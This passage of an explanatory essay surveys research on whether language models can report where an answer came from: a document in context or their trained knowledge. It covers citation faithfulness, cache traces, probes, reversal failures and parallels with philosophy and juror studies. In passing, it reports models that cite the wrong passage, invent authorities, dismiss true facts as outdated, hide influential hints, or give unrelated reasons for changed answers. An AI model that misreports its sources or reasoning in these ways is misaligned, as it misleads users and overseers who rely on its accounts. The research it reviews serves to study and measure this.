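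It is harder to tell whether the document caused the answer. The model may have copied "Paris" from the document, as GPT-2 XL did in Jin and colleagues' experiments when its prompt contained the true sentence. Removing the document wouldn't reveal this, because the model learned the capital in training and would still say "Paris". Similarly, someone who knows a friend's phone number by heart may still read it off a card, even though they would dial the same number without it.

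*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. If a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a document that agrees, its citation is correct but not faithful.

A model's report of where its answer came from can be wrong even when the answer is right. The model could recall "Paris" from its weights and attribute it to the document, or copy it from the document and attribute it to its own knowledge. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, because both sources would produce "Paris". If the document had said "Tokyo" and the model had answered "Tokyo", the answer would almost certainly have come from the document, since no model learns that in training.

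### How models choose what to cite

Many retrieval systems ask the model for a citation after every sentence, which is a kind of source report. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how much these citations depend on matching words. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages for each question. After it answered, they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, then ran the question again.

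In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The altered passage contained a fragment of the answer, so citing it was not completely arbitrary, but the passage had nothing to do with the film. The test shows that a few matching words can determine a citation, but it doesn't show which passage originally supplied the answer.

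van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They asked each question once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal states from one run to the other. Changing the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question's wording was the same in both runs. The state at the answer itself mattered less. They suggest that the model cites a document largely because it names the same thing as the question, through a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. Their analysis covered one small model and questions with a single simple structure.

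### Three explanations of a source report

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested what determines a source report when a user asks for one after the answer. They considered three explanations:

1. The model rereads the document when it gets the question about the source.
2. The model judges whether the answer fits what it learned in training.
3. The model reads a trace, meaning information about the source that it left in its key-value cache while processing the question and writing the answer.

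The researchers started with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. For each fact they wrote seven one-sentence documents: one true, two false, two about a different subject and two with no relevant fact. All seven had the same number of tokens, so the question and answer always fell at the same positions and the researchers could move cache entries between runs.

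The four models were two versions of OLMo and two of Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion weights. In the main experiments, the instructions were to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from the model's own knowledge. After each answer, the model had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". The expected results for the capital of France were as follows.

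| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The answer "Paris" appears with both reports of where it came from, so the answer alone can't determine which report the model gives. But the documents also differ, and the model could produce all of these results by looking at the document again.

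### Editing the cache after the answer

To test whether models reread the document when asked where an answer came from, Afendulev and colleagues had four models read the Tokyo sentence and answer "Tokyo". Before asking about the source, they removed the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with entries for the sentence about Canada, but kept the entries for the question and answer. The source reports did not change for any of the four models.

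The reverse edit had no effect either. When a model had answered "Paris" after reading about Canada, inserting the true sentence about France never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context". The models could quote the replacement document every time, so they could read it.

The next experiment paired two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents, only one of which supported the answer. After the answer, the researchers copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other, which kept its own document. None of the visible text changed.

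In all four models and in both directions, the source report changed in every eligible case to match the run the entries came from. A model whose only document was about melting snow now reported that it had found "Paris" in the document. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report.

The transplant didn't change the weights, the document or the answer, so neither judging the answer by stored knowledge nor rereading the document can fully explain the reports. Both might still contribute to the trace while the model is answering.

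The question comes after the document, so the question's cache entries can contain information about the document's contents. In three of the four models, copying the question's entries alone changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while copying the answer's entries alone changed at most 3%. The larger OLMo model relied more on both sets of entries together. Much of the trace therefore seems to exist before the model writes its answer.

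The main results also held with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences. Transplants changed 97.2% to 100% of reports, and removing or replacing a false paragraph left at least 98.4% of reports unchanged.

### Finding the trace

In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues looked for the part of the cache that mattered. At each layer, they compared the value vectors from runs with supporting documents to those from runs with irrelevant ones:

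d = average of (V with supporting document − V with irrelevant document)

They then added or subtracted a multiple of d in the cache of other runs, which were about kinds of fact they had not used to calculate d. Changes three times the size of the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of source reports. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

They also repeated the transplant while holding back the part of each vector that lay along such a direction. For a value vector, with u as the direction scaled to length one, the edited vector was

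v = v_donor − (v_donor·u)u + (v_recipient·u)u

This transplant copies everything from the donor run except the component along u, which keeps its original value. With a similar edit to the keys, it changed only 1.1% of reports in OLMo and none in Qwen. Copying only those components changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen.

Applying the same value directions while the model was still answering could also change the answer. With the Tokyo sentence in the context and instructions that favored the document, pushing toward memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's value to the learned one. When the instructions favored memory, pushing toward the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. So the trace is connected with the choice of source as well as with the later report.

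### What the trace records

These results show what source reports depend on, but not how often they are right. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the answer and the unedited source report matched the expected pattern. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs passed this filter. For the smaller OLMo model, only 81% to 82% of runs with irrelevant facts passed, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer. The researchers needed the filter to see whether an edit changed a report, but it means that "every eligible case" excludes runs where the report was unexpected before any edit. They also used only one wording of the question about the source.

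The expected report may not be correct. When the model answers "Tokyo", the document must be the source. When it answers "Paris" and the document supports that answer, the expected report is "context" because the instructions said to use relevant documents, but nobody checked whether the model copied the word or recalled it.

The trace might therefore record only that a relevant document was available. That would produce all four rows of the table and fit the finding that much of the trace is already present in the question's entries. But the model may have begun to retrieve its answer by the end of the question, so the timing doesn't show whether this explanation is right.

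Afendulev and colleagues kept the false document fixed and changed the instructions to try to separate the document's availability from its use. A model would answer "Tokyo" when told to prefer the document and "Paris" when told to prefer its own knowledge. The answer and the model's report of its source both changed as expected for 48.4% of facts in OLMo and 77.9% in Qwen. In those cases, the models reported "knowledge" even with a relevant document in context, so they were not just reporting that one was available. But they could have based the report on the instruction, or on the mismatch between "Paris" and the document. A direction calculated from this comparison also changed source reports, but it may partly encode the difference between the two answers. The researchers leave open whether the trace records availability, use or both.

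Ordinary editing of a conversation may also erase the trace. The experiments removed the document but kept the old cache entries for the question and answer. If a developer deletes a document and resends the rest of the conversation, the software recomputes those entries without it. A model that had answered "Tokyo" would then have no trace of having read the sentence, and could report a different source for the same answer.

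In a long conversation, models can struggle even with the easier question of whether they or the user wrote a particular word. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second. When asked immediately, the models always recognized the words they had made up. When asked after a whole block of pairs, with no correction of their mistakes, they classified 76% of the supplied words correctly but only 38% of their own, which they often attributed to the user. After the delay, their confidence also did not predict whether they were right. The models were fairly small or old, but the task should have been easy, because the conversation showed who had written each word.

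### Predicting the source from internal states

A probe might identify the source of an answer without relying on the model's report. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave four models false statements such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", followed by a question about the same fact. They labeled the source as context if the model answered "Japan" and as memory if it gave the answer it had learned. Probes trained on the models' internal states predicted the label with up to 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

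In these prompts, the answer in the document always differed from the one in the model's weights. A probe could succeed by detecting how the model resolved this conflict, which would not help when both answers are "Paris".

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by making only one source available at a time. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could produce a particular name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

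Brink and colleagues' best probes scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that such a score is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the score of a classifier that sees just the prompt. Brink and colleagues found that classifiers that saw only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the probes detected something those classifiers could not. Without further training, a simpler probe was 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions.

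That probe's score fell sharply, to 0.72, when a passage contained the correct answer in an unrelated setting, and a more complex probe dropped almost to chance. So the probes seem to respond partly to whether the answer's words appear in the text. When random passages accompanied questions the model could answer from memory, the simpler probe still labeled 92% of answers as coming from memory, so it did not treat every passage as a source.

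This method has the most difficulty with the "Paris" case, where the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it. The probe labeled 87.1% of these answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models usually take the answer from the passage when it is there. They may be right, but they had no independent record of which source the model used in these cases. In the training examples, the passage contained the answer whenever the model used the passage, so a probe that detected only whether the passage contained the answer would give a similar result.

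*Cited but Unused* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested whether two signals, measured with the document present, could distinguish recalled claims from those taken from the document. In five of six models the signals did no better than chance, and in the sixth they did worse. The paper's explanation is that a supporting passage adds little to a claim the model is already confident about, and with the passage present, both kinds of claim look alike. The useful information came from the model's predictions without the document and from how much the document changed them. These results don't refute Brink and colleagues, whose probes used different signals, but the probes' training examples never contained both sources at once.

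### Familiarity with a text

Some detectors respond to whether the model has seen a document before, which is easy to confuse with whether it used the document. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal states with and without a passage in the context. Half of the passages came from Wikipedia versions dated before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training. The rest were from after February 2018, and the researchers treated them as unseen.

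Given one passage of each kind, the detector ranked them correctly 71% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. It still worked fairly well when the two groups covered similar topics. It did no better than chance on another dataset, where the researchers thought the groups differed in origin as well as in exposure.

Yu and colleagues say that their method can't establish which source a particular answer came from. A model can read a fact from a passage even if it has seen that passage many times, just as a person may look up a date in a familiar book. A new passage can also lead a model to recall something it learned elsewhere. If a detector finds that an old encyclopedia article about the Pellam Museum is familiar to a model, this shows only that the model could have recalled the address on Mill Street.

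### "I already knew that"

Suppose the model that read the engineer's report says the bridge opened in 1934 and adds "I already knew that". The remark implies that the date was in its weights before it read the report, and may also suggest that its answer came from the weights. But the model could have known the date and still copied it from the report, just as a model can know that Paris is the capital of France and still copy that from the page.

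The remark is weak evidence for either claim. If it depends on the kind of trace that Afendulev and colleagues found, it may reflect what was available to the model when it answered, rather than what the model could have said before reading.

Training can also change how a model describes its sources. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept claims in its prompt sometimes invented authorities to support them or dismissed the true fact as outdated.

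Models also leave out influences that clearly changed their answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed misleading hints on medical questions in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hints, while Claude mentioned them about half the time. Leaving out a hint is not the same as denying it, but asking directly doesn't always reveal the influence. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues changed models' answers by inserting text into the models' reasoning. When asked to explain the change, the models often gave unrelated reasons.

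A better test is to ask the same question several times, in different words, in new conversations without the report. If the model keeps answering 1931, it probably could not have produced the right date without the report, and "I already knew that" is probably false. If it answers 1934 every time, the date is part of its parametric knowledge, but its original answer may still have come from the report. In *Cited but Unused*, models could produce 10% to 60% of the claims classed as coming from the document without seeing the document.

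## Having information, having access to it and using it

A model can "have" information in one sense and not in another, so it helps to separate four conditions:

1. The information is stored. The weights, the context or a source the model can consult contains it in some recoverable form.
2. The information is accessible. The model can draw on it now, for the question at hand.
3. The information influences the output. Without it, the model would write something else, or would write the same things with different probabilities.
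4. The model cites the information as a reason.

(Philosophers also use "access" for a kind of consciousness, but nothing here depends on whether a model is conscious.)

Suppose an assistant gives directions to visitors, and a city database contains a notice that the Pellam Museum has moved to the harbor. Until the assistant searches the database, the notice is stored but not accessible. Once a search puts the notice into the context, the assistant can draw on it, but the notice probably won't change its answer to a question about the weather. The notice does influence the answer if it leads the assistant to send a visitor to the harbor, whether or not the assistant mentions it.

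A citation can also change while the answer stays the same, as in Khan and Bhuyan's Batman example, so anyone who claims that something influenced the output has to specify which part.

### What counts as having evidence

Philosophers draw similar distinctions for people. If Max is smiling, that is evidence that he is happy. But if he is a thousand miles away and you have no way of knowing that he is smiling, his smile makes no difference to what you should believe. Schroeder (2009) uses this example in *what does it take to 'have' a reason?* to show that only evidence a person has can affect what it is rational for them to believe.

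Richard Feldman proposed in 1988 that information stored in a person's mind is evidence the person has only if it is both available and acceptable. He counts information as available only if the person is currently thinking of it, so people have very little evidence at any moment. Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, objects that people know where they live even in a dreamless sleep. If knowledge requires supporting evidence, Feldman's account implies that sleepers don't know where they live, because they aren't thinking of any evidence.

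Counting everything stored in memory as evidence has the opposite problem of including too much. Kevin McCain describes Sara, who has a memory of rain on a particular day when she was three, but could recover it only through years of therapy. It seems wrong to say that she now has good reason to believe it rained that day. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes someone who once heard from a reliable source that a certain newscaster is usually wrong. They can no longer recall this, and they trust him because most newscasters are reliable. If the forgotten testimony still counts as evidence, their trust is unjustified, and they couldn't find out why by reflecting.

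McCain proposes a compromise, on which evidence is available if the person is aware of it or is disposed to bring it to mind when reflecting on the question. Perrine's counterexample is Ray, a prejudiced scholar whose own careful studies support one of his conclusions. Ray could summarize the studies if asked, but when he considers the conclusion himself, only his prejudices come to mind. The studies still seem to be evidence he has. Perrine then considers a weaker version, which requires only the ability to bring evidence to mind by reflecting. The counterexample to this version is Hal, whose attention span is too short for him to reflect on anything. But when someone asks where his sister lives, he remembers his visits and gives the right city, so his memories also seem to be evidence he has.

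Hal is a useful comparison for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. Such a model doesn't reflect in the way McCain describes, but a question can still lead it to state a fact stored in its weights. A test of access should therefore look at what the model can do when asked. Ray's case shows that information can be accessible without being used. Similarly, a model could quote the museum's notice on request, yet give directions to the old address stored in its weights.

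Feldman's other test, acceptability, excludes claims that a person believes for no good reason. Someone who decides on a whim that the museum has moved to the harbor doesn't gain evidence that it now has a sea view. Schroeder accepts this result but explains it differently. On the view he explores, even an unjustified belief provides some evidence for what follows from it, but the lack of justification always defeats that evidence. Other kinds of evidence can be defeated too. If Max says he will come to a party, that is evidence that he will, but it counts for less, perhaps nothing, once you learn that he often lies.

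Both explanations imply that a model with good reason to distrust a prank notice shouldn't conclude from it that the museum has moved. But they describe what a believer ought to conclude, so the notice may still influence the model's directions. A believer can also have evidence without using it. Schroeder describes Maria, who has good reason to believe something but believes it because she read it in her horoscope.

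### Believing something already, or being ready to believe it

A person can have a dispositional belief without thinking about it, while an occurrent belief is currently in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) introduces dispositional belief with an example like that of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, although the thought rarely crosses his mind.

Robert Audi distinguishes a dispositional belief from a disposition to believe. Someone who has never considered whether 7,412 is even will believe that it is as soon as the question comes up, but it would be odd to say that they had believed it for years. Harry's opinion about ties, by contrast, is a dispositional belief, because he already holds it.

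Alvin Goldman gives the further example of a train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. If he opened them, he would have good grounds for beliefs about the landscape, but he doesn't have those beliefs yet. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, points out that philosophers who define belief by dispositions usually exclude dispositions that depend on new information from the senses. The passenger also isn't disposed to think that he believed these things all along.

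An unsearched database is like the view from the train before the passenger looks out. A model that would search the database, find the notice and accept it has only a disposition to believe that the museum has moved. A fact in the weights is more like Harry's opinion, since the model needs only a suitable question to produce it. When the notice is in the context, the model has already taken in the information, as the passenger does when he looks out of the window, though he may still fail to notice something in plain view.

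The absence of stored sentences in a model's weights is not a special reason to deny that the model has dispositional beliefs, because human memory doesn't store sentences either. Frise reviews evidence that memory keeps fragments and the general sense of what people learn, and reconstructs the rest when they recall it. He argues that if a stored belief requires a stored representation with the same content, people have no stored beliefs. On the dispositional account, they can have many. The same choice between accounts arises for models.

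### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some beliefs are partly outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, finds the same address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

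One objection is that Otto believed only that the museum was at whatever address the notebook gave. Clark and Chalmers reply that this complicates the explanation needlessly. Otto uses the notebook for everything, so every explanation of his actions would need an extra step about the notebook, and nobody adds such a step about memory when explaining Inga's actions. Otto could lose the notebook, but they point out that Inga could also lose access to her memory, for instance by drinking too much.

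"The Extended Mind" gives four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, he can get the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. The paper leaves open whether the last feature is necessary. The table applies these features to three places where a model's information might be.

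| Feature | Database not yet searched | Document in the context | Fact in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly consulted | Only if the model reliably searches before it answers | Yes, but only while it remains in the context | The weights are always in use, but not every fact in them |
| Easily available | Only through a search, which may miss it | Usually | For some questions and not others |
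| Automatically accepted | Unknown until the model reads it | Often, depending on wording and instructions | Often, unless a document contradicts it |
| Accepted in the past | Only if the model checked or wrote the entry | Only if the model accepted it earlier in the conversation | No clear equivalent in training |

The unsearched database fits Clark and Chalmers's conditions worst. They think the internet would usually fail several of them. A database comes closer if the assistant wrote the entries and searches them before every answer, and a file of notes that the software loads into each new conversation comes closer still. A document that a user attaches once is more like a guidebook that Otto consults on a single trip, which they say would be a much weaker case for a standing belief. But if the believer exists only for one conversation, as some views hold, the document may be available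 for most of the believer's existence.

Calling something a belief doesn't determine when it can influence an action. Suppose Otto starts a letter to a friend before he opens his notebook, and nothing else has reminded him of the museum's address. Clark and Chalmers would say he already believes the museum is on 53rd Street, but the words he has written can't depend on the notebook's entry about it. If a model and its database together count as one believer, the same is true of whatever the model writes before it searches.

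### Facts a model can recite but not use

A model can't always access information stored in its weights. Lukas Berglund and colleagues called one such failure the "reversal curse". A model that learns in training that X is Y's son may be unable to say who Y's child is, although it easily answers if that sentence is in its context.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat this as part of a wider problem. The name comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When they later wanted food or water, they went straight to it, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training often fails to give models this ability. Their example is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". A model trained on this sentence should be able to say whom Plato taught. It should also be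 able to say who taught Aristotle if the sentence is in its context, but it will generally fail if the sentence is not there.

To test this, they trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. The training data contained 20,000 relations in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals, and the researchers held back the other 200 reversals for the test. The models had therefore seen thousands of examples of how reversal works. They could recall the original facts and could reverse a fact given in the context, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals when the original fact wasn't in the context.

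The gap is even clearer in a test with codebooks, each of which matched 40 symbols to their codes. The models saw the complete codebooks in training, but the encoding exercises for some codebooks left out certain symbols. Afterwards, the models could recite those codebooks, and they could encode text correctly when the codebook was in their context. Without it, they failed to encode text made up of the omitted symbols. Whether they could access the entries for those symbols therefore depended on the task.

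Putting the relevant training document back into the context largely solved both problems. Lampinen and colleagues used what they call oracle retrieval, which guarantees that at least one of the supplied documents is relevant, so the result shows what a perfect search could achieve. The models also had to learn to use such documents. When the training data contained no examples of using one part of a text to complete another, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks.

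These were small models trained on artificial facts, so the results don't show how often current commercial models fail in this way. A large training corpus states many facts in both directions, and developers can add missing reversals. In another test, models also did fairly well on reversals when similar entities had similar properties, because they could infer the answer from the resemblance.

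A model's access to information therefore depends on the question. A model that can't name the architect of a bridge may still be able to include the bridge in a list of the architect's works. A closed-book test that covers a fact in only one direction can miss information that the weights contain, and that information might still influence the model's answer to some other question.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

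In one mathematical sense, processing a document is the same as changing the weights, even though these results make the context look very different from the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalence for a general class of networks that includes transformers.

After attention has mixed information between tokens, the next step in a layer multiplies each token's vector by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the document, and a + δ the vector it produces with the document. The document then changes the result of the multiplication from Wa to W(a + δ). The same result is possible without the document if the weights change by

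ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, which must not be zero. Many other changes to W would also work, but this is the smallest. It has rank one, which means that it affects only inputs with a component along the direction of a.

As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose the weight is 5, and attention produces 2 without the document and 3 with it. The result with the document is 5 × 3 = 15. To get 15 from 2, the weight would have to be 7.5. Suppose that for another token, attention produces 4 without the document and 5 with it. The result with the document is 25, and to get 25 from 4, the weight would have to be 6.25. The same document is therefore equivalent to a different weight for each token.

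For a full transformer, the equivalent change also adjusts some vectors that the layers add. Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas in a ten-layer transformer trained on a simple prediction task. The outputs with the document in the context matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million.

Dherin and colleagues stress that the altered weights are only another way to describe the result, and that the hardware processes the document in the ordinary way. The real weights stay the same, so the document has no effect on other conversations. The equivalent change depends on the token being processed, so no single set of new weights reproduces a document's effect exactly. The researchers did find one fixed change that approximated the effect for many inputs, but in a one-layer model on a very simple task.

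The theorem does weaken one argument against saying that a model believes claims in its prompt. The argument is that only the weights can hold a model's beliefs and that the context is just text. But when the model writes its answer, a sentence in the context can have the same effect as a suitable change to the weights. If a defender of the dispositional account looks only at that answer, it can't matter whether the sentence or the weight change produced it.

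But beliefs also involve what a believer would do in other situations, and the equivalence holds for only one computation at a time. The equivalence doesn't make a claim in the prompt as resistant to challenge as one the model learned in training, or preserve the claim after the document is gone. The theorem also doesn't show that reading is learning in any psychological sense, because it would hold even for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues describe the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they acknowledge that any sequence of added changes can be written in that form.

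A text may affect a model's unrelated answers differently depending on whether the model trains on it or reads it in context. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short, odd texts, one of which associated joy with the color vermilion. After training on that text, a model was more likely to write that sand or polluted water was vermilion. Across 1,320 texts, the effect was strongest when the model had given the key word a very low probability before training. This link between low probability and a stronger effect was much weaker when the researchers put the texts into the context instead. The models were small or are now old, and the comparison between training and context covered only this link.

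The difference between weights and context is partly one of degree. Both can supply the same information for an answer, but they differ in how long the information lasts, which questions bring it out and how easily someone can remove it. Ease of removal matters to anyone who wants to know what effect a piece of information had, because removing a document from the context is far easier than removing a fact from the weights.

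### Defining influence and deferral

Dherin and colleagues compare the same computation with and without a piece of text, and the same idea provides a definition of influence. Let d be a piece of information, such as the engineer's report, and let c be everything else in the context. Let y be a possible output. The influence of d is the difference between the distributions p(y | c, d) and p(y | c), meaning the probabilities of all possible outputs with and without d. One way to put a number on it is

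influence = ½ Σ |p(y | c, d) − p(y | c)|

with the sum running over all possible outputs. The result is 0 if d makes no difference, and 1 if no output that is possible with d is possible without it. Sun and colleagues instead measured how many times more likely a particular word became, which is more sensitive when the word was rare to begin with.

One of two ways to delay the influence of information d is to defer access to it, which means keeping d out of the context until a stated step, such as the end of the model's first answer. Before that step, the model computes p(y | c).

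Deferring use means that d is already in the context or the weights, but

p(y | c, d) = p(y | c)

for everything the model writes before the stated step. After that step, the two can differ. The model has to achieve this through its own processing. Whoever makes the claim should also specify whether y includes the model's hidden reasoning. A model might discuss the report at length in its reasoning and still give its visible first answers with exactly the same probabilities as before.

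Exact equality is a very strict requirement, because the report is likely to cause tiny differences even when they have no practical effect. A usable test allows influence up to a limit, such as 0.01.

If the user's message says "do not use the report yet" and researchers delete the report, the instruction refers to something that isn't there, which could itself change the answer. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the instruction and varying the date in the report, so that one version gives 1934, another gives 1931 and a third gives no date. If the first answers have the same distribution for all three versions, the date in the report isn't influencing them. For information in the weights, the comparison would require an otherwise identical model that had never learned it, which researchers rarely have.

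### Why silence is not enough

In an invented example, three assistants have the engineer's report in their context. The user asks when the bridge opened and tells them to give their own view first and use the report only in a final answer. None of them mentions the report in its first answer. Without the report, all three would answer the same way. The table gives the percentage of first answers of each kind.

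| First answer | Any assistant without the report | Assistant A with the report | Assistant B with the report | Assistant C with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 70 | 70 | 45 | 88 |
| 1934 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Not sure | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Only Assistant A defers its use of the report. Assistant B gives the report's date four times as often as it would otherwise, and the report's influence on its answers is ½ × (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.30. Assistant C avoids the report's date, 1934, perhaps because giving it would look like cheating. The influence on C is ½ × (0.18 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.18. C answers "1931" more often because of the report, though a user might take that confident answer as a sign of independence.

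A single reply isn't enough to tell these assistants apart, because "1931" is the most common first answer for all of them. A hundred replies with the report and a hundred without would almost certainly show the report's effect on Assistant B, whose share of 1934 answers rises from 10% to 40%. To detect a smaller rise, from 10% to 12%, with reasonable confidence, researchers would need at least 2,000 replies of each kind. They can avoid much of this sampling if they can read the model's probabilities directly.

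The final answers matter too, because the first answers alone don't show whether Assistant A was able to use the report. If it switches to 1934 in 90% of its final answers, it was able to use the report all along, and deferral is a good description of what it did. If it still gives 1934 only 10% of the time, it may have overlooked the report or been unable to use it.

Experiments that require a model to keep a secret need the same comparison, because the model can avoid saying a word that still affects everything else it writes.

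### Jurors who have to disregard evidence

Courts often ask jurors to do something similar. When a witness mentions inadmissible evidence, the judge may tell the jurors to disregard it, which means reaching the verdict they would have reached without hearing it. This is stricter than deferring use, because the jurors must never use the evidence, but researchers test it the same way, by comparing the verdicts of mock jurors who heard the evidence with those of mock jurors who didn't.

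Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 such tests from 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. Excluded evidence moved verdicts in the direction it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

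Results vary between experiments. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial. Excluded evidence in the defendant's favor made them less likely to convict, but excluded evidence against the defendant had no significant effect. Jurors can also overcorrect, like Assistant C. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* describes jurors who try so hard to ignore evidence against a defendant that they start to favor the defendant.

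Giving jurors a reason to disregard evidence sometimes helps. Steblay and colleagues found that instructions to disregard prosecution evidence were less effective when the judge gave no reason. But the kind of reason seems to matter. Pickel (1995) tested mock jurors with hearsay and prior convictions, and concluded in *Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* that a legal explanation does not help. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors disregarded evidence that the judge excluded as unreliable, but not evidence excluded on a legal technicality.

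A juror who learns that evidence is unreliable has a good reason to stop believing it, and then has little need to disregard it deliberately. When a judge excludes evidence on a technicality, the evidence is as convincing as before, so only this case tests whether people can set aside something they still believe. Similarly, a warning that a report may contain errors gives a model a reason to doubt the report, but a request to wait until the final answer does not.

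Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four additions to the judge's instruction. They made jurors suspicious of why the evidence had come up, gave them a substantive reason to disregard it, had them commit to doing so, and had them advise future jurors. The four additions worked best together. A second experiment, on a hypothetical murder trial, compared jurors who received all four with jurors who received only the instruction, jurors who heard the evidence without any objection, and jurors who never heard it. The additions lowered conviction rates. Lowering the rate is an improvement only until it matches the rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, because below that the excluded evidence would be helping the defendant.

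These results don't predict how well models will do, because models process text differently and companies can train them to follow such instructions. Models are also easier to test, because researchers can run the same weights on the same text as often as they like, with and without the report. They can't erase a juror's memory and repeat the trial, so they have to compare different groups of people.

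Courts can also delay or deny jurors' access to evidence. If a lawyer objects before the witness answers, the judge can hear the dispute with the jury out of the room. If the judge then excludes the evidence, the jurors never learn what it was, so they have nothing to disregard.

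## Holding a thought without writing it down

A person can think about lemons while copying out a sentence about a painting, or choose a secret word at the start of a guessing game and remember it until the end. A language model has to do these two things differently. While it writes a reply, its internal states can carry information that never appears in the text. On the next turn, it has only its weights and the text the software puts into its context, so it may lose a secret word that nobody wrote down.

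### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for information that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They used the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger also used to count words such as "false" in a model's internal states.

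The lens starts from a vector h, which the model computes for one token partway through its layers. If researchers change h very slightly, the vectors in the final layer change too, both for that token and for later ones. A Jacobian is the table of numbers that gives the rate of each change. In a single text, these rates depend on what the model happens to be doing there. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general readiness to say a word, so for each layer they averaged the rates over 1,000 texts and over the positions in each text:

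J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

To read a particular state, they then calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here J·h estimates what the state would contribute to the final layer, and norm rescales the result. W, the model's own last step, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

As a simplified example, suppose that raising one number in h by 0.01 raises the score for "orange" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, which average 2. If the number in h is 4 in a new text, it adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the score for "orange", before any rescaling. A high score means that states like this one tend to make the model say "orange" at some point, though the model may not be about to say it here.

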